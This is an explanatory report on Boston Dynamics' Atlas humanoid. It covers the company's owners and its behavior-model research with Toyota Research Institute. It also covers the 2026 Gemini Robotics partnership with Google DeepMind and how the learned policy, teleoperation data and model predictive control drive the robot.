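# Boston Dynamics' turn from Toyota Research Institute's behavior models to Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics

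## Atlas, its owners and how robots learn from data

Boston Dynamics is a robotics company in Waltham, Massachusetts, best known for walking robots. It sells Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites, and Stretch, which unloads boxes in warehouses, and it has begun to build a humanoid called Atlas for factory work. In October 2024 the company agreed with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), a research arm of the Japanese carmaker, to develop learned behavior for Atlas. In January 2026 it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, to put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models into Atlas. Whether Google's models replaced Toyota's or were added to them depends partly on what each kind of model does in a robot and partly on who owns Boston Dynamics.

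### The company and its owners

Boston Dynamics split off from a legged-robot laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, according to *谁在改造波士顿动力？*, a company history published by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost in October 2026. In its early years it mostly did simulation work. It went back to building machines under contracts from DARPA, the US military's research agency, for which it developed BigDog, a four-legged robot meant to carry soldiers' supplies over rough ground. Sponsors like DARPA pay for research results and do not order hundreds of the same machine.

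Google completed its purchase of Boston Dynamics on 13 December 2013, as Chang reported in *Google Buys Boston Dynamics, Gets a Bunch of Scary Robots* (2013). Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, had led Google's robotics acquisitions. After he left, the team struggled to find its place, former employees recalled in Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). In November 2015, TMTPost recounts, Jonathan Rosenberg, then temporarily running Google's robotics, asked for enough revenue to cover costs within a few years and did not want 30 percent or more of the resources going to projects that needed ten years. But Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, held that the research was itself the way to a product. The robots of that period cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to build, and some cost more than a million.

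In June 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. Robert Playter, who later became Boston Dynamics' chief executive, recalled that during Google's ownership, repeated questions about products from Google's co-founder Larry Page pushed the team towards a smaller, electric four-legged robot. That robot became Spot, which went on sale in 2020.

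The South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor Group took control of Boston Dynamics on 21 June 2021, in a deal that valued the company at $1.1 billion. Hyundai then held 80 percent and SoftBank 20 percent (Boston Dynamics, 2021). Hyundai bought the remaining shares in 2026. Unlike Google or SoftBank, Hyundai runs car plants where a humanoid might work, and its affiliate Hyundai Mobis can make the robot's actuators, the motor units that drive its joints.

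The 2024 agreement paired Boston Dynamics, a Hyundai subsidiary, with Toyota Research Institute (TRI), the laboratory of a rival carmaker. TRI has offices in Los Altos, California, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and its head, Gill Pratt, is also Toyota's chief scientist. TRI gave its founding year as 2015 in a 2023 release and as 2016 in the partnership announcement. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini family of general-purpose AI models, is now a supplier to Boston Dynamics. Its parent company, Alphabet, sold Boston Dynamics in 2017.

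### Two versions of the electric Atlas

Boston Dynamics has used the name Atlas for several robots. The first, in 2013, relied on a cable for power and computing. Later hydraulic versions ran, jumped and did backflips without one. In April 2024 the company retired the hydraulic robot and introduced an electric one. Boston Dynamics' *Electric New Era for Atlas* named Hyundai as the first customer to test it. The electric robot can turn its arms, head and torso 360 degrees, according to CBS News' *How Boston Dynamics upgraded the Atlas robot*. This lets it stand up from the floor in ways no person could.

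Boston Dynamics and TRI used that 2024 machine, a prototype, for the work they published in August 2025. According to that publication, the robot has 50 degrees of freedom, meaning its joints can move in 50 independent ways, including seven in each gripper. A pair of stereo cameras in the head supplies the images. The team also used a test stand identical to the robot's upper body but without legs. The stand has 29 degrees of freedom and lets researchers study how the robot handles objects without also having to make it walk.

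The product version of Atlas appeared on 5 January 2026 at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. Boston Dynamics (2026) listed 56 degrees of freedom, a reach of 2.3 meters and a lifting capacity of 50 kilograms. The company's sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), gives 50 kilograms as the instant capacity, 30 as the sustained capacity and 20 as the limit for one hand. The robot stands 1.9 meters tall and weighs 90 kilograms. Its battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting, and the robot can change it unaided in three minutes. Atlas can work autonomously, or staff can control it through a virtual-reality headset or steer it from a tablet.

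The hands are also new. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid* in the trade publication The Robot Report, described them as four-fingered, and the sales sheet lists touch sensing in the fingers and palm. Roboticists call a particular body, with its own joints, hands and sensors, an embodiment. A program that learned to send joint positions to the prototype's grippers cannot be expected to work unchanged on different hands, so results from 2025 do not automatically carry over to the product.

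### The layers of robot software

Moving a metal part from a cart to a shelf in a factory involves three layers of control for Atlas. The task layer sets the order of steps: go to the cart, take the right part, put it on the second shelf and check that the cart is empty. The motion layer plans the movement, including where to place the feet, how to grip the part and a path for the hand that clears the edge of the shelf. The balance layer keeps the robot upright by adjusting its hips and the force of its feet on the floor many times a second, including as the hand takes the part's weight.

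*Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation*, a 2025 survey by Gu, Li and colleagues, makes much the same division and calls the layers task planning, motion planning and whole-body control, in which legs, torso, arms and hands move as one coordinated system. All the layers rely on perception, the software that turns camera images and other readings into a description of the surroundings. In Robotics 24/7's *Atlas Humanoid Robot Gets a Grip in New Videos From Boston Dynamics*, Boston Dynamics engineer Pat Marion distinguished perception, which lets the robot recognize what it is seeing, from autonomy, which lets it choose, at a high level, what to do next.

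Boston Dynamics has long specialized in Atlas's balance layer. It mainly uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion using a physical model of the robot. At each step, the controller takes the measured state of the body, predicts how different actions would change it over the next few moments, and searches for the actions that best achieve the task. The model must be detailed enough to capture what matters but simple enough for the computer to finish in time. An inaccurate prediction usually makes Atlas fall, according to the company's *Picking Up Momentum*.

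For the hydraulic robot's parkour routines, the model covered only the body's total center of mass and inertia. To let Atlas carry things, engineers extended it to every joint, the momentum of every limb segment, and the forces between the robot and the object in its hands. This kind of controller can shift the robot's weight back before a heavy part leaves the cart, instead of reacting once the robot has begun to tip.

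### Why hand-programmed behavior was slow to extend

MPC fills in the details of a motion, but it needs a motion to start from. For parkour, engineers supplied a library of them, as Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas* explains. They designed each vault or jump ahead of time with trajectory optimization, which calculates a motion within the limits of the motors. They also gave the robot a rough map of the course with the stunts marked on it. During the run, perception located the real obstacles, the software picked the closest matching template, and MPC adjusted force, posture and timing. The same template worked for jumping off a 40-centimeter platform or a 52-centimeter one, and if someone moved a box half a meter to the side, Atlas still found it. If the box was moved much further, the robot stopped.

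Boston Dynamics called it impractical to prepare such a library with a motion for every combination of moving and manipulating objects, and its engineers found a partial workaround. To make Atlas throw a tool bag onto a scaffold, they gave the controller a stock 180-degree jump and a separate path for the bag, and MPC merged the two. Someone still had to specify the bag's path. On the cart-and-shelf job, someone would have to specify a grasp for every shape of part and a response for each thing that can go wrong, such as a part that slips or a bin lid that falls shut.

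Soft objects such as rope and cloth are harder to program for because they have no fixed geometry. Gu and colleagues also point out that the number of possible combinations of contacts explodes once any part of the robot's body may touch an object. In *New Generative AI Technique Brings Researchers One Step Closer* (2023), Toyota Research Institute (TRI) described roboticists spending many hours on sophisticated code or trial and error, often to get behavior that worked only on narrow tasks in tightly controlled settings.

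### Learning from demonstrations and from practice

The alternative is to train a policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Here the policy is a neural network. In imitation learning, it learns from demonstrations, most of which come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely. At Boston Dynamics, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's head cameras, and trackers transfer the movements of the operator's hands, chest and feet to Atlas. The system records the sensor readings and the operator's commands at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar commands from similar readings.

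During teleoperation, the person handles the task and motion layers while MPC keeps the robot upright. The trained policy sends commands through the same interface the operator used, so it replaces the operator in the motion layer. Boston Dynamics' own controller still runs beneath it.

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) introduced the term large behavior model (LBM) in 2023, by analogy with large language models. An LBM is a single policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks and directed by a language prompt. As a step towards one, TRI announced that it had taught robots more than 60 skills, including pouring liquids and using tools, by supplying new data without writing new code. Each new skill took dozens of demonstrations. TRI reported the count itself and gave no success rates, so the count is better evidence of how quickly the method adds skills than of how reliable they are. Boston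 Dynamics reported that it could similarly improve Atlas with new data and no change to the algorithm. Early policies could not cope when a part fell to the ground or a lid closed, so the team recorded examples of the robot recovering and retrained the network, which produced policies that could recover.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrator. The policy improves by trial and error against a reward, usually in simulation, where falls do no damage. Boston Dynamics taught Atlas to lift a refrigerator this way, by having it practice on a very large number of simulated variations, as its engineers explain in Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot*. RL serves the balance layer and the more athletic part of the motion layer. Gu and colleagues consider pure RL, without demonstrations, often prohibitively inefficient for humanoids because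 they have many joints. A policy trained only in simulation must also cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Gu and colleagues also think the rivalry between RL and MPC is overstated, since engineers can combine the two.

None of these methods gives a robot much general knowledge. Developers are drawn to foundation models, large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, because they offer more of it. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images and text and outputs text. Given a picture of the cart, a VLM could list the steps for clearing it, which is work for the task layer. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in images and language and outputs robot motion, so it belongs mainly to the motion layer. Developers usually build a VLA on a trained VLM, hoping that its knowledge of objects and words will carry over into movement. According to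 Gu and colleagues, humanoid builders had successfully used foundation models as task planners by the start of 2025, but training one to run the whole chain from camera to motor was still an emerging area.

An LBM and a VLA are alternatives for much the same role in the robot, while a VLM can work with either by giving instructions to whichever policy moves the arms. In an August 2025 account, before the DeepMind announcement, the Boston Dynamics and TRI team listed both kinds of Google-style model, VLMs and VLAs, among its next research directions, for longer tasks and open-ended reasoning.

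Demonstrations replace hours of programming with hours of teleoperation, and Gu and colleagues describe data from real robots as expensive and slow to collect. Boston Dynamics and TRI wrote in 2025 that the robot can learn whatever a person can demonstrate. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Crowe nearly the same thing in 2026, with an exception for tasks that need sensors the robot lacks. Both TRI and Google DeepMind expect to need fewer demonstrations over time. TRI predicted in August 2025 that stronger LBMs would learn new behaviors from less data, and Parada described work on letting Atlas handle objects it has not seen before.

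### Timeline

- **13 December 2013:** Google completes its purchase of Boston Dynamics.
- **9 June 2017:** SoftBank announces that it will buy Boston Dynamics from Alphabet.
- **21 June 2021:** Hyundai Motor Group completes its purchase of 80 percent of the company.
- **April 2024:** Boston Dynamics retires the hydraulic Atlas and introduces the electric prototype.
- **16 October 2024:** Boston Dynamics and TRI announce their research partnership in Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
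- **August 2025:** Boston Dynamics and TRI show a large behavior model controlling the whole robot.
- **5 January 2026:** Boston Dynamics presents the product version of Atlas and announces the partnership with Google DeepMind.
- **21 September 2026:** Boston Dynamics announces the opening of the Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC), Hyundai's site in Georgia for training and testing robots on factory work.

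## What the 2024 and 2026 announcements say

Both partnerships were announced in press releases about a page long. Toyota Research Institute (2024) published the first jointly with Boston Dynamics on 16 October 2024. Boston Dynamics (2026) issued the second from Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, as Hyundai presented its robot plans at the Consumer Electronics Show.

Releases like these are good evidence of what the partners wanted to make public on that date, including who spoke for each side, where the teams would work and what they hoped to build. They are much weaker evidence of the contract, because companies usually keep prices, ownership of results and exit terms private. The praise also tends to be interchangeable. In October 2024, Boston Dynamics and TRI called Atlas "an ideal platform for advancing the science of AI-based manipulation skills". Four months later, Boston Dynamics' *Partnership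 will focus on using reinforcement learning* used the same words to announce a different Atlas project, with the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI Institute), a research organization that Hyundai funds.

The table covers only the two releases and leaves out what executives told reporters.

| | With TRI, October 2024 | With Google DeepMind, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Speed up the development of general-purpose humanoids, using TRI's LBMs and Atlas | Integrate Gemini Robotics foundation models with the new Atlas |
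| Boston Dynamics contributes | The electric Atlas, with software for commanding and teleoperating its whole body | The new Atlas; nothing else specified |
| The partner contributes | LBMs, and experience with computer vision and language models | Gemini Robotics models, and work on new ones |
| Leaders | Scott Kuindersma (Boston Dynamics) and Russ Tedrake (TRI) | None named; Alberto Rodriguez (Boston Dynamics) and Carolina Parada (Google DeepMind) give the quotes |
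| Place of work | Boston | Both companies |
| Robots | The electric prototype | The product version |
| Target use | General-purpose robots; no industry named | Industrial tasks, beginning with carmaking |
| Use of Atlas data | Training LBMs | Not mentioned |
| Exclusivity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Ownership of results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Payment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

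### The 2024 agreement with Toyota Research Institute

Boston Dynamics and TRI called their deal a joint research agreement. Their main hypothesis was that a large model already trained on many tasks would let a humanoid learn new skills quickly, including skills that need dexterous hands and the whole body. Boston Dynamics would supply Atlas and the means to control it by programmed commands and teleoperation. The teams would use both methods to collect data on Atlas's performance across a range of tasks. They would use this data to help train TRI's LBMs, then evaluate the models on the robot and in simulation.

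Under the agreement, the teams also planned to study how best to train a humanoid, whether their models could use sensing across the whole body, and how people and robots interact. They also wanted to develop safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Making one is harder for a learned policy than for a programmed routine, because no engineer has written down what the robot will do in each situation.

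TRI's reputation rested largely on diffusion policy, a method that generates robot motions much as image generators produce pictures. TRI had used it to teach robots many individual tasks. The next step was a single model that could learn many tasks at once, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Toyota Joins With Hyundai's Boston Dynamics on AI-Powered Robots* (2024). Tedrake, who then ran robotics research at TRI, wanted a robot that had learned to beat eggs to be able to fold a shirt too, and said TRI was "well on our way". So Boston Dynamics was joining an effort to build a model that was not yet finished.

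Executives at both companies declined to give Bloomberg a timeline or a budget. They described the work as fundamental research that might eventually have commercial uses. Aaron Saunders, then Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer, said the company planned to put humanoids with narrowly focused tasks into Hyundai factories "in the coming years" while working with Toyota on the longer-term goal of AI-enabled, multitasking robots.

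Under that plan, the first Atlas robots to reach a factory did not need TRI's research. They could do one or two jobs with whatever software Boston Dynamics had ready, and the general-purpose model could come later.

The partners also had somewhat different customers in mind. Gill Pratt, the head of TRI, told Bloomberg that one goal was to bring robots onto assembly lines and eventually into homes, to help care for older people. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Crowe in January 2026 that selling humanoids to households first was the wrong strategy, because the robots cost too much, can do too little and lack adequate safety standards. He still wanted Boston Dynamics to enter homes at some point, and imagined a robot helping him out of bed in 20 years. This difference need not have caused trouble in a research project, where both companies could use the same results,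 but it would matter more once one of them had a product to ship.

### The 2026 partnership with Google DeepMind

By January 2026 Boston Dynamics had a machine it meant to sell, and it tied the new partnership to that product. The two companies wanted humanoids to perform "a wide variety of industrial tasks", starting in the car industry. Saunders had described a similar multitasking robot in 2024 as the longer-term objective.

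In the release, Boston Dynamics also explained why it entered the humanoid business, writing that it announced a commercial humanoid only in 2024, after it became clear that advances in AI had sped up the training and deployment of robots. If so, the company's case for selling Atlas has depended on learned behavior from the start, and a partner that supplies this behavior supplies much of what makes Atlas worth buying.

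Rodriguez, the director of robot behavior for Atlas, said Boston Dynamics chose a partner because it needed help to establish "new kinds of visual-language-action models", or VLAs. Rodriguez added that nobody was better suited than DeepMind to build reliable, scalable models for use across many tasks and industries. The stated need for help is more informative than the praise, which is common in partnership announcements. Boston Dynamics had spent three decades making robots move, and it was saying that it needed outside help with the models that would now direct the movement. Rodriguez did not say whether the company lacked computing power, training data, researchers or access to a large pretrained model like Gemini.

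Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, said DeepMind had developed Gemini Robotics to bring AI into the physical world and wanted to find out what was possible with the new Atlas while it developed further models. According to TechSpot, which drew partly on interviews by Wired, Parada told reporters that carmaking was a great place to start but that DeepMind intended to expand to more and more applications. TechSpot also reported that Playter wanted robots that understand the context they are working in and can handle any object with their hands.

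TechSpot also described the deal as covering Spot, the four-legged robot, and expected tests of Gemini-powered Atlas robots in Hyundai car factories to begin soon. The release doesn't mention Spot or factory tests. It names only Atlas, and the only locations it gives for the work are the two companies.

In the 2026 release, Boston Dynamics called the DeepMind project a "joint research effort" and expected it to start "in the coming months". The two deals therefore cannot quite be summed up as research with Toyota and a product with Google. The companies did not list tasks, report success rates or give a date by which a Gemini model would run on a customer's robot.

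The main difference was the deadlines around the research. Crowe reported that Hyundai expected Atlas to sequence parts (sort them into the order the assembly line needs) at scale in 2028 and to take on complex assembly in 2030. Hyundai also planned to have the capacity to build up to 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028. The TRI project had no public schedule of this kind.

The people who spoke for Boston Dynamics also came from different parts of the company. Kuindersma, who led the work with TRI, was senior director of robotics research, and Rodriguez worked specifically on the behavior of Atlas. This fits a shift from general research towards the product, but it is weak evidence. The 2026 release does not name a project leader, and Rodriguez may simply have been the right person to quote.

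In 2024 the partners proposed to study safety cases, but the 2026 release mentions safety only in passing. Rodriguez wanted models that companies can deploy "safely and efficiently", and Parada used the same words about scaling robots. TechSpot also reported Parada saying that Gemini would add a layer of protection by reasoning about its own actions to prevent dangerous ones. Such a check could help, but a model can repeat a mistake when it checks its own plans, and a factory would still need the kind of evidence that a safety case collects.

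### Who gets the robots and the data

The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas* that the joint research would use a new fleet of Atlas robots at both Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind. Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics had already committed every Atlas it would build in 2026, all to either DeepMind or RMAC, Hyundai's robot training center. Other customers would have to wait until 2027. Neither account gives the size of the fleet.

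Supplying DeepMind with a fleet of robots is a bigger commitment than any Boston Dynamics made publicly to TRI. In 2024 Boston Dynamics and TRI promised to work together in Boston, near TRI's Cambridge office, and did not mention sending robots to Toyota. With a fleet in its own laboratory, DeepMind can collect demonstrations and test new models every day without waiting for access to another company's robots. Boston Dynamics was giving DeepMind some of the first units of a product it could not yet supply to paying customers.

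The flow of data may prove more important than the robots. Under the TRI agreement, Atlas data would help train TRI's models. The DeepMind release does not mention data, but TechSpot wrote that data from Boston Dynamics' robots would help refine Gemini and improve its grasp of physical interaction. TechSpot does not attribute this claim to anyone at either company, so it is weaker evidence than a published term would be. The claim is still plausible, because Parada told Crowe that real-world data is expensive to collect, and a fleet of humanoids working in car plants would produce a lot of it.

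If Atlas data goes into Gemini, other robot makers could benefit. TechSpot reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has compared the company's plan for Gemini in robotics to Android, Google's operating system, which runs on many brands of phone. DeepMind designs Gemini Robotics to work on robots of any shape and size. A model that learned to handle door panels from Atlas could therefore improve a competitor's robots, unless the contract prevents it. Boston Dynamics could have negotiated a private version of the model or limits on what DeepMind may do with the data, but nothing either company has published shows whether it did.

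The Android comparison also suggests that DeepMind did not intend to work with Boston Dynamics alone. Boston Dynamics, too, had more than one partner. Its February 2025 project with the RAI Institute used reinforcement learning to develop behavior for Atlas while the TRI research, whose LBMs learn from demonstrations, was under way. Any exclusivity clause in the TRI agreement must therefore have been narrow enough to allow the RAI Institute project.

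When Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics in March 2025, it named Boston Dynamics as one of the trusted testers, outside companies with early access, for its embodied reasoning model. That model plans steps and tracks progress but needs a separate policy to move the robot. Boston Dynamics could in principle have used it to plan while an LBM controlled the same robot's movements, but being a tester does not mean that it did so, or that it ran the model on Atlas at all. Boston Dynamics was named as a tester in the middle of the TRI project, almost ten months before it and Google DeepMind announced a partnership.

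### Whether DeepMind replaced TRI

Neither Boston Dynamics nor TRI appears to have announced an end to their collaboration. The January 2026 release does not mention TRI, but a company introducing a new partner has no particular reason to mention an older one. On the same day, Crowe wrote that Boston Dynamics was working with both TRI and the RAI Institute on AI. Crowe added that it was unclear how the DeepMind deal would affect them, "but changes may be coming", and gave no source for this last remark.

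The best argument that Google DeepMind replaced TRI is that the two partners offered much the same thing. In 2024 TRI described its goal as "multi-task, vision-and-language-conditioned foundation models for dexterous manipulation", meaning models that take in images and language, handle many tasks and move the robot's hands. That is very nearly a description of a vision-language-action model (VLA), which Rodriguez said Boston Dynamics needed a partner for. Boston Dynamics had also sounded satisfied with TRI's approach only a few months earlier. In TRI's August 2025 release, Kuindersma said the joint work gave "a glimpse into how we're thinking about building general-purpose robots", and expected that training one network on many long tasks would improve generalization.

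At least two explanations would reconcile these statements. Boston Dynamics may have concluded that TRI's models would not improve fast enough, or could not draw on enough general knowledge, for a product that Hyundai wanted in its factories by 2028. Or it may have wanted to develop two kinds of model in parallel and compare them, a sensible approach when nobody knows which will work best. Rodriguez's phrase "new kinds" of VLA fits either explanation.

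The allocation of robots is also some evidence that DeepMind replaced TRI. If RMAC and DeepMind were to get every product Atlas built in 2026, none was left for TRI. But the work with TRI had used the prototype and its legless test stand, and Boston Dynamics could have kept using those, since a research team doesn't need the newest robot to study how a policy learns.

The more important changes were on Toyota's side. TRI spun out Walden Robotics in January 2026, the same month as the DeepMind announcement, with Tedrake as chief executive, according to The Robot Report's *Walden Robotics launches at $1.1B valuation for general-purpose robots* (2026). The Boston Dynamics project therefore lost one of its two leaders, at least in his role at TRI. Walden also builds on LBMs. NextView, a venture capital firm that invested in Walden, wrote that the company was taking TRI's LBM work out into the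 world, and described that work as including the Atlas collaboration. As an investor, NextView has an incentive to overstate what Walden took over from TRI, and it did not say whether any rights or contracts moved with the people.

Walden does not need Atlas because it makes its own robots, which have two arms and a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Tedrake told The Robot Report that the company was developing the whole system, from the hardware to the applications. Its robots have been working in a Toyota plant in North America since February 2026, and they moved from a first pilot to production tasks in under two months. Popa (2026) reported in *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs* that, according to Tedrake, people on the factory floor did not want legged robots yet. This is a considerable change of emphasis for Tedrake, who had spent the previous year or so co-leading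 a project on a walking humanoid.

Toyota has backed this approach financially, co-leading Walden's first funding round of $300 million. *400.000 neue Roboter* (Ciupek, 2026) reports that Toyota is also developing its own humanoid, Eley, which rolls on wheels and grips with two fingers. Citing Nikkei Asia, Ciupek reported that Toyota planned to use 400,000 robots of its own design, 150,000 in its own plants and the rest at group companies and large suppliers. In Canada, Toyota was testing humanoids from Agility Robotics, an American competitor of Boston Dynamics. These are the parent company's decisions, and TRI could in theory continue its research on Atlas regardless. But they show that Toyota is getting its factory robots from several sources, none of which is Boston Dynamics.

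The timing alone does not establish whether one decision led to the other. Boston Dynamics may have turned to DeepMind because it learned that TRI's LBM group was about to leave, or Tedrake's group may have found it easier to leave because Boston Dynamics was looking elsewhere. The decisions may also have been unrelated, since a startup with outside investors and a partnership between two large companies both take months to arrange, and neither company has publicly connected them.

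One article does put the collaboration in the past. In 2026, the business technology website i-SCOOP described Atlas as a platform on which Toyota "previously partnered". It cited no source and gave no end date for the partnership, so the phrase may be only the writer's assumption.

It is therefore too strong to say that Boston Dynamics chose DeepMind instead of TRI in January 2026. As far as outsiders could tell, it was still working with TRI when it added DeepMind. The TRI collaboration has probably shrunk or lapsed since then, and it cannot have continued in its original form after Tedrake left TRI. A joint paper based on experiments from after January 2026, or a clear statement from Kuindersma or TRI that the work continued, would be enough to overturn that judgment.

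Even if the partnership formally ended, Atlas might still use TRI's methods, because Boston Dynamics' engineers helped build the 2025 system and would still know how to collect demonstrations and train a policy on them. The company's right to use the jointly trained models in a product it sells depends on who owns them, and neither partner has published those terms.

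## How the Toyota and Boston Dynamics behavior model controls Atlas

The large behavior model (LBM) that Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (TRI) presented in August 2025 is one neural network with 450 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in camera images, readings from Atlas's joints and a written prompt, and outputs targets for the robot's hands, feet and torso, spaced a thirtieth of a second apart. Boston Dynamics' model predictive control (MPC) software then works out how to reach those targets without letting the robot fall.

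Boston Dynamics described the development process as a loop. Operators record demonstrations, and the team checks and labels them, trains the network on all of them together, and tests the resulting policy. The team then uses the policy's failures to decide what to record next and whether to change the network.

### Recording demonstrations

A policy trained by imitation can only be as good as the movements in its recordings, so Boston Dynamics invested heavily in the teleoperation system. The operator's headset overlays the camera view with the robot's state, current targets and sensor readings, to give the operator the same information as the policy. If operators could walk around a bin and look into it, their movements would depend on something missing from the recorded images, and the policy could not learn what prompted them. However, operators also get tactile feedback, while the policy's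 published inputs include only images, the prompt and proprioception (the robot's measurement of its own posture).

The early version of the system tracked the operator's head, hands and chest. It mapped movement one to one, so moving a hand a centimeter moved the robot's hand a centimeter. Operators could make Atlas crouch to the floor or stretch to a high shelf, but they could not move its feet, which ruled out many tasks.

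The team then added a tracker to each of the operator's feet. Atlas now copied which feet the operator had on the ground, when the operator meant to step, and the support polygon, the area of floor enclosed by the feet. This made walking possible and also helped when the robot was standing still. To take parts out of a tote on the floor without hitting it, Atlas needs a wide stance and bent knees. With foot trackers, the operator can put Atlas in that stance by standing the same way.

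Boston Dynamics explained that model predictive control (MPC) on the older hydraulic Atlas can trade off an object's position against the robot's balance when something pushes the robot. If an operator reaches too far, the controller should therefore compromise between following the reach and keeping the robot upright.

Collecting data this way takes a lot of human work. American Bazaar reported in January 2026 that Kevin Bergamin, a member of the LBM team, demonstrated the process for the television program *60 Minutes*. He wore the headset and guided the robot's hands and arms through each task until Atlas succeeded. Boston Dynamics was therefore still presenting teleoperation as a way to train Atlas in the month it announced the Google DeepMind partnership.

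### Checking, labeling and pooling the data

Boston Dynamics credited much of its success to high-quality demonstrations and to software for reviewing them, rejecting bad ones and giving operators feedback, but it did not publish its criteria. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) gives more detail about the tabletop robots on which TRI developed its models, and includes an example that shows why bad demonstrations are hard to filter out.

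Some of TRI's recordings began with the robot hardly moving, because the operator was slow to start or the interface was still loading. Policies trained on these recordings had trouble getting started in simulation. To fix this, TRI deleted everything before the gripper had moved 5 centimeters or turned 15 degrees. This helped policies trained on a single task, but the multitask model got worse and more often began a task nobody had asked for. In the end, TRI kept the idle stretches for the broad first round of training and removed them only when it later specialized the model for simulated tasks.

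Labels connect the recorded demonstrations to the prompt. Each recording in TRI's own data had one instruction written by a person and five rewordings by ChatGPT, so that the policy would not depend on exact phrasing. Some recordings from other laboratories had no label, so TRI gave them the generic instruction "do something useful".

The Atlas policy learned from data from several robots. Boston Dynamics combined recordings from Atlas, the legless test stand, simulation and a TRI collection called Ramen. The test stand runs the same software as Atlas, so its recordings are easy to combine with Atlas's. They lack only values for the torso and feet. Simulation also uses the robot's own software, including the VR interface, so an operator can record demonstrations there without using a physical robot.

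The Ramen data comes from robots much less like Atlas. The TRI LBM Team's own share is 545 hours, covering 532 tasks and 64,262 demonstrations, and the team collected most of it with two Franka robot arms at a table, each with a simple two-fingered gripper. The full collection adds about 1,150 hours from other laboratories' robots. Boston Dynamics wrote only of "TRI Ramen data", which most likely means the 545 hours. No comparable total exists for Atlas. Oitzman (2025), in *From teleoperation to autonomy*, first put Boston Dynamics' teleoperation data at 20 hours, then corrected the article to say that the company had collected more. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the policy's skill came from TRI's recordings rather than Atlas's own.

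For the testing step, Boston Dynamics used both simulation and the real robot, and stressed the need to know with confidence when one policy is better than another. TRI had a strict protocol for such comparisons, in which evaluators did not know which policy they were watching.

### Inputs, outputs and the controller underneath

The Atlas model builds on TRI's tabletop LBM, and the two share their basic timing.

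| | TRI's tabletop LBM | Atlas LBM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Two arms fixed at a table | Atlas prototype, or the test stand |
| Images | Six, from cameras on the wrists and around the table | Stereo pair in the head |
| Other inputs | Hand poses, gripper widths, prompt | Proprioception, prompt |
| Outputs | Poses of both hands, gripper widths | Poses of both hands, both feet and the torso; neck rotation; gripper joint positions |
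| Actions per second | 10 | 30 |
| Predicted at once | 16 actions (1.6 seconds) | 48 actions (1.6 seconds) |
| Executed before the next prediction | 8 actions (0.8 seconds) | 24 actions (0.8 seconds) |
| Training objective | Noise prediction | Flow matching |

TRI writes each pose as nine numbers, three for position and six for orientation, so its tabletop model outputs 20 numbers per action and 320 per prediction. If the Atlas model uses the same encoding, its five poses, 14 gripper joints and neck rotation take 60 numbers per action and 2,880 per prediction, nine times the tabletop model's 320.

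The policy directly sets the gripper joints and neck rotation, which make up 15 of the prototype's 50 degrees of freedom. For the other 35, mainly in the arms, legs and torso, the controller finds joint movements that put the hands and feet where the policy specifies. Because the policy uses the same control interface as the operator, Boston Dynamics could reuse network designs from its earlier policies, which did not involve walking, and just add outputs.

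Toyota Research Institute (2025) announced that a single LBM had "direct control of the entire robot" and treated the hands and feet almost identically. It added that other humanoids with similar abilities usually have one system for walking and balance and another for the arms. The claim of direct control is fair if it means that the model chooses where every limb should go. The same learned behavior then includes both the decision to step sideways to reach a shelf and the reach itself. But software written by Boston Dynamics' engineers still keeps the robot upright during that step.

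Later work by others splits control in a similar way. In *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a policy also predicts 48 steps at a time, setting targets for the pelvis, hands and feet, and separate software turns those targets into whole-body movements.

### From Diffusion Policy to flow matching

The network's design goes back to Diffusion Policy, a method that university researchers and TRI published in 2023. Siyuan Feng, Eric Cousineau, Benjamin Burchfiel and Russ Tedrake co-wrote that paper and later worked on the Atlas model.

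People do the same task in different ways, and a network trained to imitate them by giving one best answer tends to average those ways. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem. It gives the example of a robot that has to push a T-shaped block from below. The robot can go around the block on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes runs straight into the block. The paper's method starts from random numbers and refines them in repeated passes into a complete sequence of actions. Different random starts can lead to the left route or the right one, and the robot does not switch between them halfway because it gets a whole sequence at once. Over 15 benchmark tasks, Diffusion Policy beat earlier methods by an average of 46.9 percent. It also worked better when it output positions instead of velocities, and the Atlas model outputs positions too.

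To train the network, Chi and colleagues add noise to a recorded action sequence and have the network estimate what they added:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \varepsilon^k - \varepsilon_\theta(O_t,\; A_t^0 + \varepsilon^k,\; k) \right\|^2$$

Here $A_t^0$ is the recorded sequence starting at time $t$, $\varepsilon^k$ is the noise, $k$ is the noise level, $O_t$ is what the robot observed, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. Because the network can estimate the noise, it can also be used to remove it gradually.

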